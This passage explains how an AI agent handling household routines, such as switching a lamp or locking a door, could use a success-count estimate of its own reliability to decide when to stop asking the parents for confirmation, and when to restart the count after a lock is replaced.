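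An agent could count its right and wrong guesses, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for each step of a task. In the simplest version, it starts with no evidence and estimates its chance of being right as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), after *s* successes and *f* failures. With no failures, it would pass the lamp's threshold of 0.85 after five successful evenings and the lock's threshold of 0.97 after 32. Until then, it could keep asking about the door, or the parents could save the routine so the agent no longer has to guess.

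The count is reliable only if there is good evidence for each success. An evening without complaints may mean that the door was rightly locked, or that nobody tried it. The agent should also start counting again when the parents replace the lock, even if they keep the same name for the routine, because successes with the old lock are weak evidence about the new one.
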